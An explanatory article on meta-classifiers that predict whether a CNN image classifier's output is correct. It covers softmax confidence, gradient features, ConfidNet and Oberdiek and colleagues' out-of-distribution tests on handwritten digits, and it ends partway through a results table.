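# Meta-classifiers that predict whether a CNN is right, trained only on in-distribution data, and the problem of unknown unknowns

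## What are correctness meta-classifiers and unknown unknowns?

A correctness meta-classifier is a model that predicts whether another model's classification is right. That other model, the base classifier, is usually a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes an image through layers of small learned filters to assign it to a class. The meta-classifier uses numbers the base classifier produces along the way to estimate whether its answer is correct. It doesn't need the true label, which is unavailable once the system is in use. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) names autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as fields that need such estimates, since a human can still review a mistake if it is flagged in time.

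The meta-classifier learns from examples that usually come from the same source as the base classifier's training images, so its training includes nothing about how the base classifier behaves on other kinds of image. Oberdiek and colleagues called these other images "unknown unknowns", a phrase that has a different meaning elsewhere in machine learning.

### A classifier that has to choose

Take a CNN that reads handwritten digits. Its last layer produces ten numbers, one for each digit, which practitioners call logits. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

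p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(0)) + … + exp(z(9))]

The digit with the largest p is the prediction. That largest value is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline for confidence. Softmax entropy uses all ten values and measures how evenly the network spreads its probability. For q classes, Oberdiek and colleagues define it as

E = −(1 / log q) × Σ p(k) log p(k)

which gives 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same share. Suppose an image of a 7 yields 0.96 for "7", 0.03 for "1" and 0.01 for "2". The MSP is 0.96 and the entropy is about 0.08.

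Suppose someone shows the network a letter B. The ten values still add up to 1, because there is no eleventh output for "not a digit". Softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes", as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. The probability often concentrates on one digit rather than spreading thinly over all ten, partly because softmax exponentiates the logits. If one logit leads the other nine by 3, its class gets about 69% of the probability, and a lead of 5 raises that to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a digit classifier (a fully connected network, not a CNN) and found that it gave its top class 91% on average. On real digits that it misread, the average was 86%.

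Developers first divide their labelled images into three parts. They fit the network's weights on the training set, use the validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for a final measurement. If they divide a single collection at random, all three parts are in-distribution (ID), meaning they follow the same distribution as the training images. Test accuracy then estimates how accurate the network will be on more images from that distribution. It may not be a good estimate for out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are drawn from any other distribution.

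### Predicting right or wrong

The meta-classifier has only two classes, however many the base classifier has. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines the meta-classifier's target as a failure label, which is 1 when the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 when they agree. For an image of a 7, the failure label is 0 if the CNN outputs "7" and 1 if it outputs "4".

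For the letter B, the label is 1 whatever the CNN outputs. If the CNN gives 0.90 to "8", 0.06 to "3" and 0.04 to "6", the MSP is 0.90 and the entropy is about 0.17. The CNN is then a little less confident than it was for the 7, but these values are well within the range that a slightly untidy digit might produce. A good meta-classifier would accept the 7 and flag the B, but one trained only on digits has to rely on how such values related to the CNN's mistakes on digits.

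The simplest way to predict whether a CNN is right is to reject every prediction whose maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls below a chosen cut-off. This requires no second model, so a meta-classifier is worthwhile only if its learned combination of signals does better.

### Ordinary inputs, covariate shift and new-class shift

A CNN makes mistakes even on ordinary in-distribution (ID) inputs. For example, it may misread a hastily written 7 that looks like a 1, though the image comes from the same source as the training data.

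Under covariate shift, the images look different but still belong to classes that the base classifier can predict. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the usual definition, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. A 7 photographed in poor light is still a 7, but the network may misclassify it. Jaeger and colleagues give other examples, including corrupted images, medical images from a different scanner or clinic, and unfamiliar breeds of a familiar animal.

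New-class shift, which many papers call semantic shift, means that the image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, as when the digit reader is given the letter B. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a model should make no prediction on such inputs. They vary a lot in how far they are from the original task. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. A meerkat is a new class but still an animal, while a photograph of a house number is unrelated to the task.

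Real inputs can combine the two shifts, as a dim photograph of a B does. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes, one for what the image shows and one for everything else about it.

By convention, research on meta-classifiers counts every prediction under new-class shift as an error, and Oberdiek and colleagues define errors this way. This is odd in edge cases, such as when a CNN is counted wrong for classifying the letter O as a zero, a mistake most people would make too. But the convention makes detecting new classes a special case of predicting errors, so researchers can try to do both with one meta-classifier.

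Covariate shift doesn't fit that scheme. The dim 7 is out-of-distribution, but if the network outputs "7", the prediction is correct. Jaeger and colleagues therefore distinguish the failure label from an "outlier label", which marks an input as unusual whether or not the classifier got it right. A detector that flags every unusual image would score well against the outlier label but badly against the failure label whenever the base classifier still classifies those images correctly. A detector's success at spotting letters is therefore weak evidence that it can predict errors on dim digits.

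### AUROC and AUPR-Out

Researchers mostly grade a meta-classifier by how well its scores rank errors against correct predictions. They measure this with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC as the probability that the scores put a randomly drawn correct prediction and a randomly drawn error in the right order. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

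Suppose six predictions each have a suspicion score. The two errors have scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and the four correct predictions have 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each error with each correct prediction gives eight pairs. The error has the higher score in seven of them, all except the pair with the error at 0.5 and the correct prediction at 0.7, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%.

AUPR-Out is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors (or OOD inputs) as the class to be found. If someone inspects the six predictions in order, starting with the most suspicious, precision is the share of inspected cases that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors found so far. A common approximation to the area is the average of the precision values at each point where an error is found. Here the errors are the first and third cases inspected, where precision is 1/1 and 2/3, so the average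 is 83%.

If each correct prediction is replaced with ten that have nearly the same score, errors become rarer, with 40 correct predictions and still two errors. The AUROC stays the same, because 70 of 80 pairs are in order. But the inspector now finds the first error at once and then checks ten correct predictions before reaching the second, where precision is 2/12. AUPR-Out falls to 58%. Random scores would also get a lower AUPR-Out, since theirs roughly equals the share of errors, which is 33% in the small set and 5% in the larger one.

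An AUPR-Out figure therefore means little without the error rate beside it. Hendrycks and Gimpel's own results show how misleading it can be to compare such figures across datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their classifier erred on 1.7% of test images, and the MSP reached an AUROC of 97% but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 48%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error rate was 21%, the AUROC a poorer 87%, and the precision-recall area 62%. The ranking was worse on the photographs and the precision-recall figure still came out higher, with errors about twelve times as common. (Hendrycks and Gimpel call this measure AUPR-Err for ordinary mistakes and keep AUPR-Out for OOD inputs; Oberdiek and colleagues use AUPR-Out for both.)

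Neither measure depends on a particular threshold, so a high value doesn't establish that a threshold chosen in advance will work. The measures also don't account for the base classifier's accuracy, which is one reason Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all thresholds.

### From meta-recognition to out-of-distribution detection

The idea of using one system to monitor another predates the use of deep networks to do it. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) named and formally defined the idea in *Meta-Recognition*, modelling it on psychologists' work on meta-cognition ("knowing about knowing"). Their meta-recognition system receives information about the state of a recognition system, analyses its performance and sends back control signals, for example to collect more data or call an operator.

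Scheirer and colleagues' own predictor used similarity scores, such as those from comparing one face with a gallery of known people. Each new face matches at most one person in the gallery, so nearly all of its scores come from non-matches. If the top score is a true match, it should stand out from the rest. They fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for extreme values, to the upper tail of the scores and tested whether the top one was an outlier. They also described earlier work in biometrics that trained ordinary classifiers on features of such scores to predict success or failure. Those classifiers are closer to today's meta-classifiers than the Weibull test is. Scheirer and colleagues judged them very effective but without a theoretical foundation.

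Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, extended meta-recognition to deep networks. For each class, they averaged the pre-softmax activations of correctly classified training images. They then measured how far a new image's activations were from these averages and used large distances to estimate the probability that the image belonged to no known class.

A year later Hendrycks and Gimpel studied two problems together. Error and success prediction means predicting whether a trained classifier will get a particular held-out example right. In- and out-of-distribution detection means determining whether the example comes from a different distribution from the training data. They proposed the MSP as a baseline for both. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, its AUROC was 93% for finding mistakes and 95% for telling the test images from pictures of scenes.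 *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the MSP as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. In 2018 Oberdiek and colleagues addressed both problems with a single trained meta-classifier by labelling OOD inputs as errors.

### Two meanings of "unknown unknowns"

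Machine learning researchers borrowed the phrase "unknown unknowns" from Donald Rumsfeld, who spoke of "things we don't know we don't know" when he was US defense secretary. They have used it to mean two different things.

In one use of the term, unknown unknowns are inputs that a model classifies wrongly with high confidence. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes a firm whose model looks for hate speech on web pages. The firm can ask a person to check the pages where the model has low confidence, which are known unknowns, but nobody checks the confident errors because nothing suggests a problem. Attenberg and colleagues paid people to hunt for pages that caused such errors. Of the pages submitted against the hate-speech model, 27% exposed an error, compared with 9% in a conventional sample spread over confidence levels. The model had been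 fully confident in a quarter of the errors that the hunters found.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) make the same distinction in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In their example, the training images show black dogs and white or brown cats, so a model learns to classify by colour and labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* also uses "unknown unknowns" for confident wrong answers.

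The other use comes from open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that must cope with classes missing from their training. Here, whether something is an unknown unknown depends only on the training data. Bendale and Boult observe that one can train a network with an "other" class for some uninteresting objects, the known unknowns, but never with all possible unknown objects. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, define unknown unknown classes as those about which training supplied no information, neither examples nor a description. In their illustration, five digits are the known classes, five letters are known unknowns, and the remaining digits are unknown unknowns because the training set left them out.

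Oberdiek and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" in this data-based sense. Letters are unknown unknowns for a meta-classifier trained only on digits. Adding a few letters to its training set, labeled as errors, makes letters known unknowns, even if the base classifier still misclassifies them with high confidence.

The two uses overlap but are not the same. A letter B with an MSP of 0.35 is an unknown unknown if letters were absent from training, but its low confidence would make it a known unknown under Attenberg and colleagues' definition. An ordinary handwritten 7 that the CNN classifies as a 1 with probability 0.99 is an unknown unknown only under their definition. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) merges the two uses by defining unknown unknowns as unseen kinds of input for which the prediction is "generally overconfident and false". This definition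 includes an empirical claim for which the evidence is mixed. Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities, while Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD inputs tend to get lower probabilities than correctly classified inputs, by enough to make detection possible.

Rumsfeld was talking about what people know, whereas the data-based sense depends on what the training set contains. The designer of a digit reader knows that letters exist, but letters are still unknown unknowns for the meta-classifier because its training set has no record of the signals the CNN produces when shown a letter. The designer could quickly fix that by collecting some letters, but doing so would not help with kinds of input that nobody had thought of.

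## How is a meta-classifier built from validation data?

Building a correctness meta-classifier takes a trained CNN, some labelled images and a second, much smaller model. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the base classifier so that its weights stay as they are.
2. Run it on labelled images that played no part in fitting those weights.
3. For each image, record some of the numbers that the base classifier produces, such as its softmax entropy. These are the features.
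4. Compare the prediction with the true label and mark it correct or incorrect.
5. Fit a two-class model that predicts the mark from the features.

Oberdiek and colleagues randomly split 280,000 handwritten digits into 60,000 for training, 20,000 for validation and 200,000 for testing. Their small CNN had three convolutional layers and a final layer of ten outputs. For each validation digit, they recorded the entropy of the CNN's output and a set of gradient features, then fitted five meta-classifiers to these values. Four were versions of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The fifth was a neural network with one hidden layer of 15 units. They repeated the random split ten times and trained a new CNN each time, so that the results would not depend on a single split.

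The choice of second model affects which features are useful. Features from the CNN's early layers did not help logistic regression but improved the small neural network, so a weighted sum probably can't use the information they carry. Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, because earlier experiments had found a highly non-linear relation between such features and errors.

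### Why the images are held out

Training reduces a network's errors on its own training images, so these images are poorly suited to finding its weak points. For this reason, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, train a monitoring model on data the base classifier has not encountered. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the base classifier gets every training image right but many test images wrong. A meta-classifier fitted on the training images would then have no errors to learn from.

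Every image kept for the meta-classifier is one fewer for training the base classifier. Scholz and colleagues set aside 7,840 traffic sign images (20% of the training data) and 10,000 clothing images (17%), keeping the share low to avoid weakening the base classifier. Oberdiek and colleagues saved images by reusing the validation set. That set had already influenced the CNN slightly, because they cut the learning rate whenever validation accuracy stalled. This probably has little effect on the meta-classifier, but strict separation would require a fourth subset of the data.

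Held-out images are new to the CNN but still in-distribution, and so is every error the meta-classifier learns from.

### Gradient features

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, commonly the negative log-likelihood, −log p(true class). The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight and gives the direction and relative size of the adjustment. Oberdiek and colleagues compute the same gradient for a new image, but since they don't have the true class they use the predicted class ŷ:

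L = −log p(ŷ)

If the CNN gives its prediction a probability close to 1, the loss is close to 0 and little adjustment seems necessary. A large gradient is interpreted as "re-learning-stress", meaning the network would have to change a lot if its own prediction were true.

Riedlinger and colleagues reason that a well-trained network is near a minimum of its loss, so an image it classifies correctly should require only a small adjustment, while a clear mistake should require a large one. Using the predicted class in place of the true class makes the calculation possible without a label. They also warn that a large loss need not produce a large gradient in non-convex problems such as training a neural network.

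Even a small CNN has thousands of weights, so the gradient is too long to use as it is. Oberdiek and colleagues summarise it by its absolute norm (the sum of the entries' absolute values), Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), minimum, maximum, mean, skewness (how lopsided their distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). They calculate these for each layer, so a four-layer CNN gives about thirty features per image, including entropy.

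For the last layer, the gradient can be worked out by hand. That layer receives a feature vector h from the layers before it and computes one logit per class, z(k) = w(k)·h + b(k), where w(k) holds the weights for class k and b(k) is a constant. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −z(ŷ) + log Σ exp(z(j))

Let y(k) be 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. (This list of one 1 and many 0s is a one-hot vector.) Differentiating L by z(k) gives p(k) − y(k). Since z(k) depends on w(k) only through the product w(k)·h, the chain rule multiplies this by h:

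∂L/∂w(k) = [p(k) − y(k)] h

Every entry of the gradient is therefore an output term times an entry of h, and the Euclidean norm splits the same way:

‖gradient‖ = ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖

The output term behaves as the intuition requires, shrinking to 0 as the CNN becomes certain. But the length of h also affects the norm. As an illustration, take a classifier with three classes and two invented inputs:

| | Probabilities p | ‖p − y‖ | Length of h | Gradient norm | Entropy |
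|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident input | (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.126 | 10 | 1.26 | 0.35 |
| Uncertain input | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.808 | 1 | 0.81 | almost 1 |

The CNN's prediction on the uncertain input is close to a guess, but that input has the smaller gradient norm and so appears more likely to be classified correctly. Entropy, which doesn't use h directly, ranks the two inputs correctly. A meta-classifier that receives both features can learn to adjust for the length of h if its training data include enough images with similar combinations of gradient norm and entropy.

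The other summaries of the last layer follow from the same formula. Doubling h doubles the minimum and maximum but leaves skewness and kurtosis unchanged. The mean carries no information for this layer because it is always 0: p and y each add up to 1, so their difference adds up to 0. Oberdiek and colleagues found the mean, skewness and kurtosis unsuitable for thresholding on their own, but kept all three as inputs to the trained meta-classifiers.

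Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use the factorisation to save computation. Their networks classify every pixel of a street scene, and a separate backward pass for each of about a million pixels would take far too long. With the product formula they can get last-layer norms from quantities that the network has already computed. (Their printed formula omits the predicted class's own term, p(ŷ) − 1, but it factorises in the same way.)

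The length of h may help identify unfamiliar inputs, though in-distribution training data contain no examples of them. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) presents GradNorm, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that also uses the last-layer gradient, but with a uniform target in place of the predicted class. The gradient's absolute norm is again the product of a feature part, which measures the length of h, and an output part. Across four OOD test sets, the average AUROC was 75% for the feature part alone, 82% for the output part alone and 86% for their product.

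### Too few errors

An accurate base classifier gives the meta-classifier few examples of errors to learn from. If a CNN is 99% accurate, 20,000 validation images yield 19,800 correct predictions and 200 errors. A meta-classifier that marked every prediction correct would be right 99% of the time but detect no errors. With ten digits, there are also 90 ways to mistake one for another, so 200 errors provide only about two examples of each on average.

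With so few errors and about thirty features, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Regularisation limits this by penalising large weights. On test digits, Oberdiek and colleagues' plain logistic regression had an AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 97.8% for LASSO, a regularised version that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Other tasks supply many more errors. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, used networks that divide a street scene into segments such as cars and road. They tried to predict which segments matched nothing real. Their stronger network produced 45,194 segments from 500 validation images, and 11,331 of them were false. A logistic LASSO fitted to half of these segments reached an AUROC of 88% on the other half, compared with 78% for average entropy alone. Combining features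 helped here, but the LASSO also used information that entropy lacks, including each segment's size and predicted class.

Scholz and colleagues get more positive examples by changing the label. They mark a prediction as suspicious if its loss, −log p(true class), exceeds a cut-off. A wrong prediction gives the true class less than half the probability, so its loss is above 0.69. A cut-off below 0.69 therefore marks every error, plus the correct predictions in which the base classifier was least confident. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, their base classifier got 1,196 of 10,000 test images wrong, and a cut-off of 0.1 marked 3,153 as suspicious.

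Their monitoring model, which takes the image itself as input, rejected 3,709 of those test images. This lowered the error rate from 12.0% to 3.3%. Rejecting the 37% of images with the lowest maximum softmax probability (MSP) would also lower the error rate, so this large reduction alone doesn't justify training a second model.

### ConfidNet

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) replaced the correct-or-incorrect label with the probability that the base classifier gives to the true class. The meta-classifier, ConfidNet, is trained to estimate this probability, which equals the MSP when the prediction is correct and is lower, usually much lower, when it is wrong. If a CNN gives 0.96 to "7" and 0.03 to "1", the target is 0.96 if the image shows a 7 and 0.03 if it shows a 1.

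A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is correct, since no other class can have more. With K classes, a value below 1/K guarantees an error, because at least one class must have 1/K or more. Between these limits both outcomes are possible, but Corbière and colleagues report that the values for correct and incorrect predictions overlap very little in practice. Computing this probability requires the true label, so ConfidNet has to estimate it from the image, and the guarantees don't apply to its estimates.

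ConfidNet is a stack of five fully connected layers that receives features from just before the base classifier's output. Corbière and colleagues first train these layers alone to minimise the squared difference between estimate and target. They then copy the base classifier's feature-extracting layers and fine-tune the copy together with ConfidNet, so the original classifier's predictions stay the same.

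The authors found that the true-class probability was a modestly better training target than a binary correct-or-incorrect label. On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Out (which they call AUPR-Error) was 49.9% with the probability and 48.0% with the binary label. They attribute the advantage to the probability giving more information about each prediction, which helps when errors are scarce.

In the original experiments, ConfidNet had a higher AUPR-Out than the MSP on all six combinations of dataset and network. The largest gain, from 37.7% to 57.4%, came on MNIST digits with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without convolutions. On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Out rose from 45.4% to 49.9% and AUROC from 91.5% to 92.1%. All these tests used ordinary test images, and a thesis chapter on ConfidNet in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explicitly describes the problem as detecting in-distribution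 errors.

Surprisingly, given the usual reasons for holding data out, Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the base classifier's own training set. They also tried a held-out set containing 10% of the images, and AUPR-Out dropped on every combination except CIFAR-100. For the MLP it fell from 57.3% to 33.4%. An extended version of the work, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), repeated the comparison over five runs on five of the combinations, with these average values of AUPR-Out:

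| Dataset and base classifier | MSP | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 47.3% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| MNIST, small CNN | 36.1% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers), small CNN | 46.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, larger CNN | 48.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100, larger CNN | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

With held-out data ConfidNet did worse than the MSP on all three digit tasks, so on those tasks the second model was worse than having none. (The MSP figures come from the main comparison. If holding out a tenth of the images changed the base classifier, the columns are not perfectly comparable.)

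Corbière and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors in each set. On MNIST the networks were more than 97% accurate on both training and validation images, so the much smaller validation set contained no more errors than the training set. On CIFAR-100 accuracy was 95.6% on training images but only 66.0% on validation images. At those rates, 5,000 validation images contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 in the much larger training set.

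These results show that holding data out can do more harm than good when the base classifier is accurate and few images can be spared. Because the held-out set was also much smaller, they don't show that a meta-classifier learns better from images the base classifier has already seen than from new ones. Corbière and colleagues list the number of available errors as a limitation of the method and suggest generating errors artificially.

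### Soft labels and generated errors

The true-class probability has a weakness of its own. Suppose two images both belong to the first of three classes, and the base classifier outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for one and (0.4, 0.6, 0) for the other. It gets one right and the other wrong, but ConfidNet's target is 0.4 for both. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a soft label c that keeps them apart:

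- c = p(true class) if the prediction is correct
- c = −(1 − p(true class)) if it is wrong

The two images now get 0.4 and −0.6. Confident correct predictions are close to 1 and confident errors close to −1.

The researchers generate extra errors to address the imbalance. They take each correctly classified image in the meta-classifier's training set and search for a small change that makes the base classifier give a different answer. The search succeeded for 97% of images on SVHN and 100% on CIFAR-10, giving the meta-classifier roughly as many errors as correct predictions. The altered images still belong to known classes, and the researchers acknowledge that these images may not resemble the ones that cause mistakes in practice.

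The experiments used about 10,000 held-out images per dataset and base classifiers with test accuracies of 95% and 91%. The meta-classifier's features came from linear probes, which are small classifiers attached to the base classifier's layers. One version used only the final layer, and another used several. Training the meta-classifier on soft labels instead of binary ones raised the share of errors it caught by 59 to 84 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct predictions it accepted by 12 to 17 points.

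Much of this gain may come from the choice of threshold. The researchers kept the threshold at 0.5 for models with binary labels, but for the soft-label models they used validation images to choose a threshold that balanced the two shares. When errors are rare, a model seldom puts the probability of an error above 0.5, so it will miss most of them at that threshold even if it ranks them well. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, changed by about one point on SVHN, up in one version and down in the other, and stayed about the same on CIFAR-10.

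The generated errors had a similar effect. With binary labels, adding them raised the share of errors caught by 29 to 72 points, but with soft labels the gain was at most 4 points. Average precision for finding errors, which is close to AUPR-Out, fell by 2 to 7 points in all eight comparisons. Rebalancing made the meta-classifier flag more predictions without improving how it ranked them, and lowering the threshold might have had much the same effect.

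In the same experiments, ConfidNet trained on the same held-out images scored one point higher than the new final-layer version on SVHN in both AUROC and average precision for errors. Training on about 10,000 held-out images was thus enough for ConfidNet to match a newer method designed to handle the shortage of errors. The researchers did not test any of the methods on OOD inputs and left that for future work.

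## What happened when one was tested on letters, photographs and noise?

Oberdiek and colleagues tested their meta-classifiers on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and presented the results at a 2018 workshop in Siena. This was an early experiment, with networks that were tiny by later standards. In the first half of the work, they fitted every meta-classifier only to validation digits, which they described as a "puristic approach treating out of distribution cases as unknown unknowns".

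The results depended heavily on the choice of second model. A small neural network did far worse than entropy alone and was close to chance on one kind of noise. Regularised logistic regression, fitted to the same digits, did about as well as entropy.

### The test images

The digits come from EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters stored as greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. As described earlier, the split left 200,000 digits for testing, and each of the ten repetitions used a new CNN. Every convolutional layer had 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, so the CNN had roughly 6,000 to 13,000 weights, depending on how the convolutions treat the edges of the image. ResNet-18, a common classifier for photographs, has about 11 million. Oberdiek and colleagues chose the training settings from experience and didn't tune them, because high accuracy was not their goal. They don't report how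 accurate the CNNs were.

They used six kinds of OOD image:

- EMNIST letters, 20,000 of them, in upper and lower case
- Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets
- notMNIST, a set of letters in different printed fonts
- CIFAR-10 photographs, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels and converted to greyscale
- uniform noise, in which every pixel has a random shade and all shades are equally likely
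- normal noise, in which the random shades follow a bell curve

Letters are close to the original task, photographs are further from it, and noise depicts nothing. As before, every prediction on these images counts as an error.

The evaluation compares each OOD set separately with the correctly classified test digits. A separate comparison for misclassified digits measures performance on in-distribution (ID) data.

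Oberdiek and colleagues report results for the regressions on EMNIST letters, CIFAR-10 and uniform noise, and for the neural network on every set except EMNIST letters. The two are therefore directly comparable only on CIFAR-10 and uniform noise.

### Thresholds on single features

A trained meta-classifier has to beat a simple threshold, and the thresholds did well here. On misclassified digits, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), entropy and the Euclidean norm of the gradient all had an AUROC of about 97.8%. On the OOD images their AUROCs were:

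| Feature | Letters | CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.62% | 99.13% | 92.95% |
| Entropy | 88.44% | 99.42% | 93.52% |
| Euclidean norm of gradient | 87.27% | 98.34% | 91.05% |

Letters were the hardest to detect, probably because a handwritten O or l can look just like a digit, which makes high confidence from the CNN reasonable. Photographs were easy to detect, and noise was in between, even though it looks the least like digits. So how much an image looks like a digit to a person was a poor guide to how easily a threshold would detect it.

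On photographs, entropy and the gradient norm differ by only about one point in AUROC, but in AUPR-Out entropy scores 86% and the gradient norm 48%. The correctly classified digits greatly outnumber the photographs, so even a small percentage of digits with unusually large gradients can outnumber the photographs near the top of the ranking.

Gradient features tied with softmax scores on digits but did worse in later tests on larger problems. In his dissertation, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Oberdiek (2023) trained classifiers on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and on half the classes of Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. He used the smallest entry of the gradient as the uncertainty score because it had worked best in his comparisons. For finding ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 79.2%, compared with 80.7% for the MSP and 81.2% for entropy. On Tiny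 ImageNet the figures were 76.2%, 78.6% and 79.4%.

In a simpler experiment in the dissertation, Oberdiek trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane, then mapped its uncertainty over the surrounding area. Both the MSP and the gradient score indicated low uncertainty far from the boundary between the groups, even in regions with no training data. He concluded that both are unsuitable for detecting OOD inputs. That seems too strong in general, since the MSP ranked 99% of photograph–digit pairs correctly in 2018. But the experiment does show that the success on photographs came from where they happened to fall in the CNN's output, and a different kind of image could fall in a region of high confidence.

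### The small neural network

Oberdiek and colleagues trained the neural network five times for each of the ten CNNs, starting from different random weights, and averaged the results. The table compares its AUROC with that of entropy alone:

| Images compared with correct digits | Network meta-classifier | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified digits | 94.59% | 97.74% |
| Omniglot | 94.38% | 98.05% |
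| notMNIST | 85.90% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.19% | 99.24% |
| Normal noise | 56.09% | 94.36% |
| Uniform noise | 86.77% | 94.31% |
| All five OOD sets together | 80.55% | 96.04% |

Entropy was one of the network's inputs, so the network could have matched the right-hand column by outputting entropy and ignoring everything else. Instead, the extra features and the training made it worse on every row.

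On digits, the network did modestly worse than entropy, putting about 5% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 2%. On photographs, it got 19% of pairs wrong, about 25 times as many as entropy, which got less than 1% wrong. Photographs were the easiest OOD set for entropy but the second hardest for the network.

The strangest result came from the two kinds of noise. Entropy's AUROCs on them were within a tenth of a point of each other, but the network's AUROC was 87% on uniform noise and 56%, barely above chance, on normal noise. Someone who had tested the network only on uniform noise would have had no reason to expect such a poor result on normal noise.

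An average of 56% could mean that the network failed to separate noise from digits for nearly every CNN, or that it separated them well for some CNNs and ranked them backwards for others. In either case, a user with a single CNN could not rely on the network.

Uniform noise has a further complication, because the network's AUPR-Out there was higher than entropy's, at 57% against 38%, although its AUROC was lower. A small invented example shows how that can happen. Take 100 correct digits and 10 noise images, and two detectors:

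- Detector A ranks seven noise images above every digit and three below every digit. Its AUROC is 70% and its AUPR-Out is about 72%.
- Detector B ranks all ten noise images just behind the ten most suspicious digits. Its AUROC is 90% and its AUPR-Out is about 33%.

Detector A finds most of the noise without any false alarms, then treats the remaining three images as the safest in the whole collection. Detector B raises some false alarms but a generous threshold catches everything. The network's scores on uniform noise look more like those of detector A, so the higher AUPR-Out is compatible with a group of noise images that it confidently accepted. (Averaging over CNNs could produce the same pattern, if the network caught nearly all the noise for some of them and missed a lot of it for others.)

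On the other sets, AUPR-Out shows the same pattern as AUROC. On photographs it was 91% for entropy and 54% for the network, and on normal noise it was 55% for entropy and 19% for the network.

### Logistic regression on the same digits

Of the four logistic regressions, one was plain and three were regularised. Besides LASSO, these were ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, and the elastic net, which mixes the LASSO and ridge penalties. Their AUROCs, with the MSP's for comparison, were:

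| Method | Misclassified digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.82% | 87.62% | 99.13% | 92.95% |
| Plain regression | 94.76% | 85.94% | 80.26% | 89.41% |
| LASSO | 97.75% | 89.34% | 99.23% | 93.86% |
| Ridge | 97.59% | 88.63% | 98.93% | 94.08% |
| Elastic net | 97.79% | 89.27% | 98.82% | 93.47% |

LASSO, trained without any OOD images, did slightly better than the MSP on all three OOD sets, but only the gain on letters is clear. That gain was 1.7 points, and the standard errors of the two averages were about 0.2. On photographs the gain was 0.1 points, and entropy did better than both LASSO and the MSP. On uniform noise the gain was 0.9 points, with standard errors of one to two points.

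Oberdiek and colleagues put more weight on AUPR-Out, where LASSO's advantage is larger:

| Method | Misclassified digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 39.96% | 59.04% | 77.10% | 40.10% |
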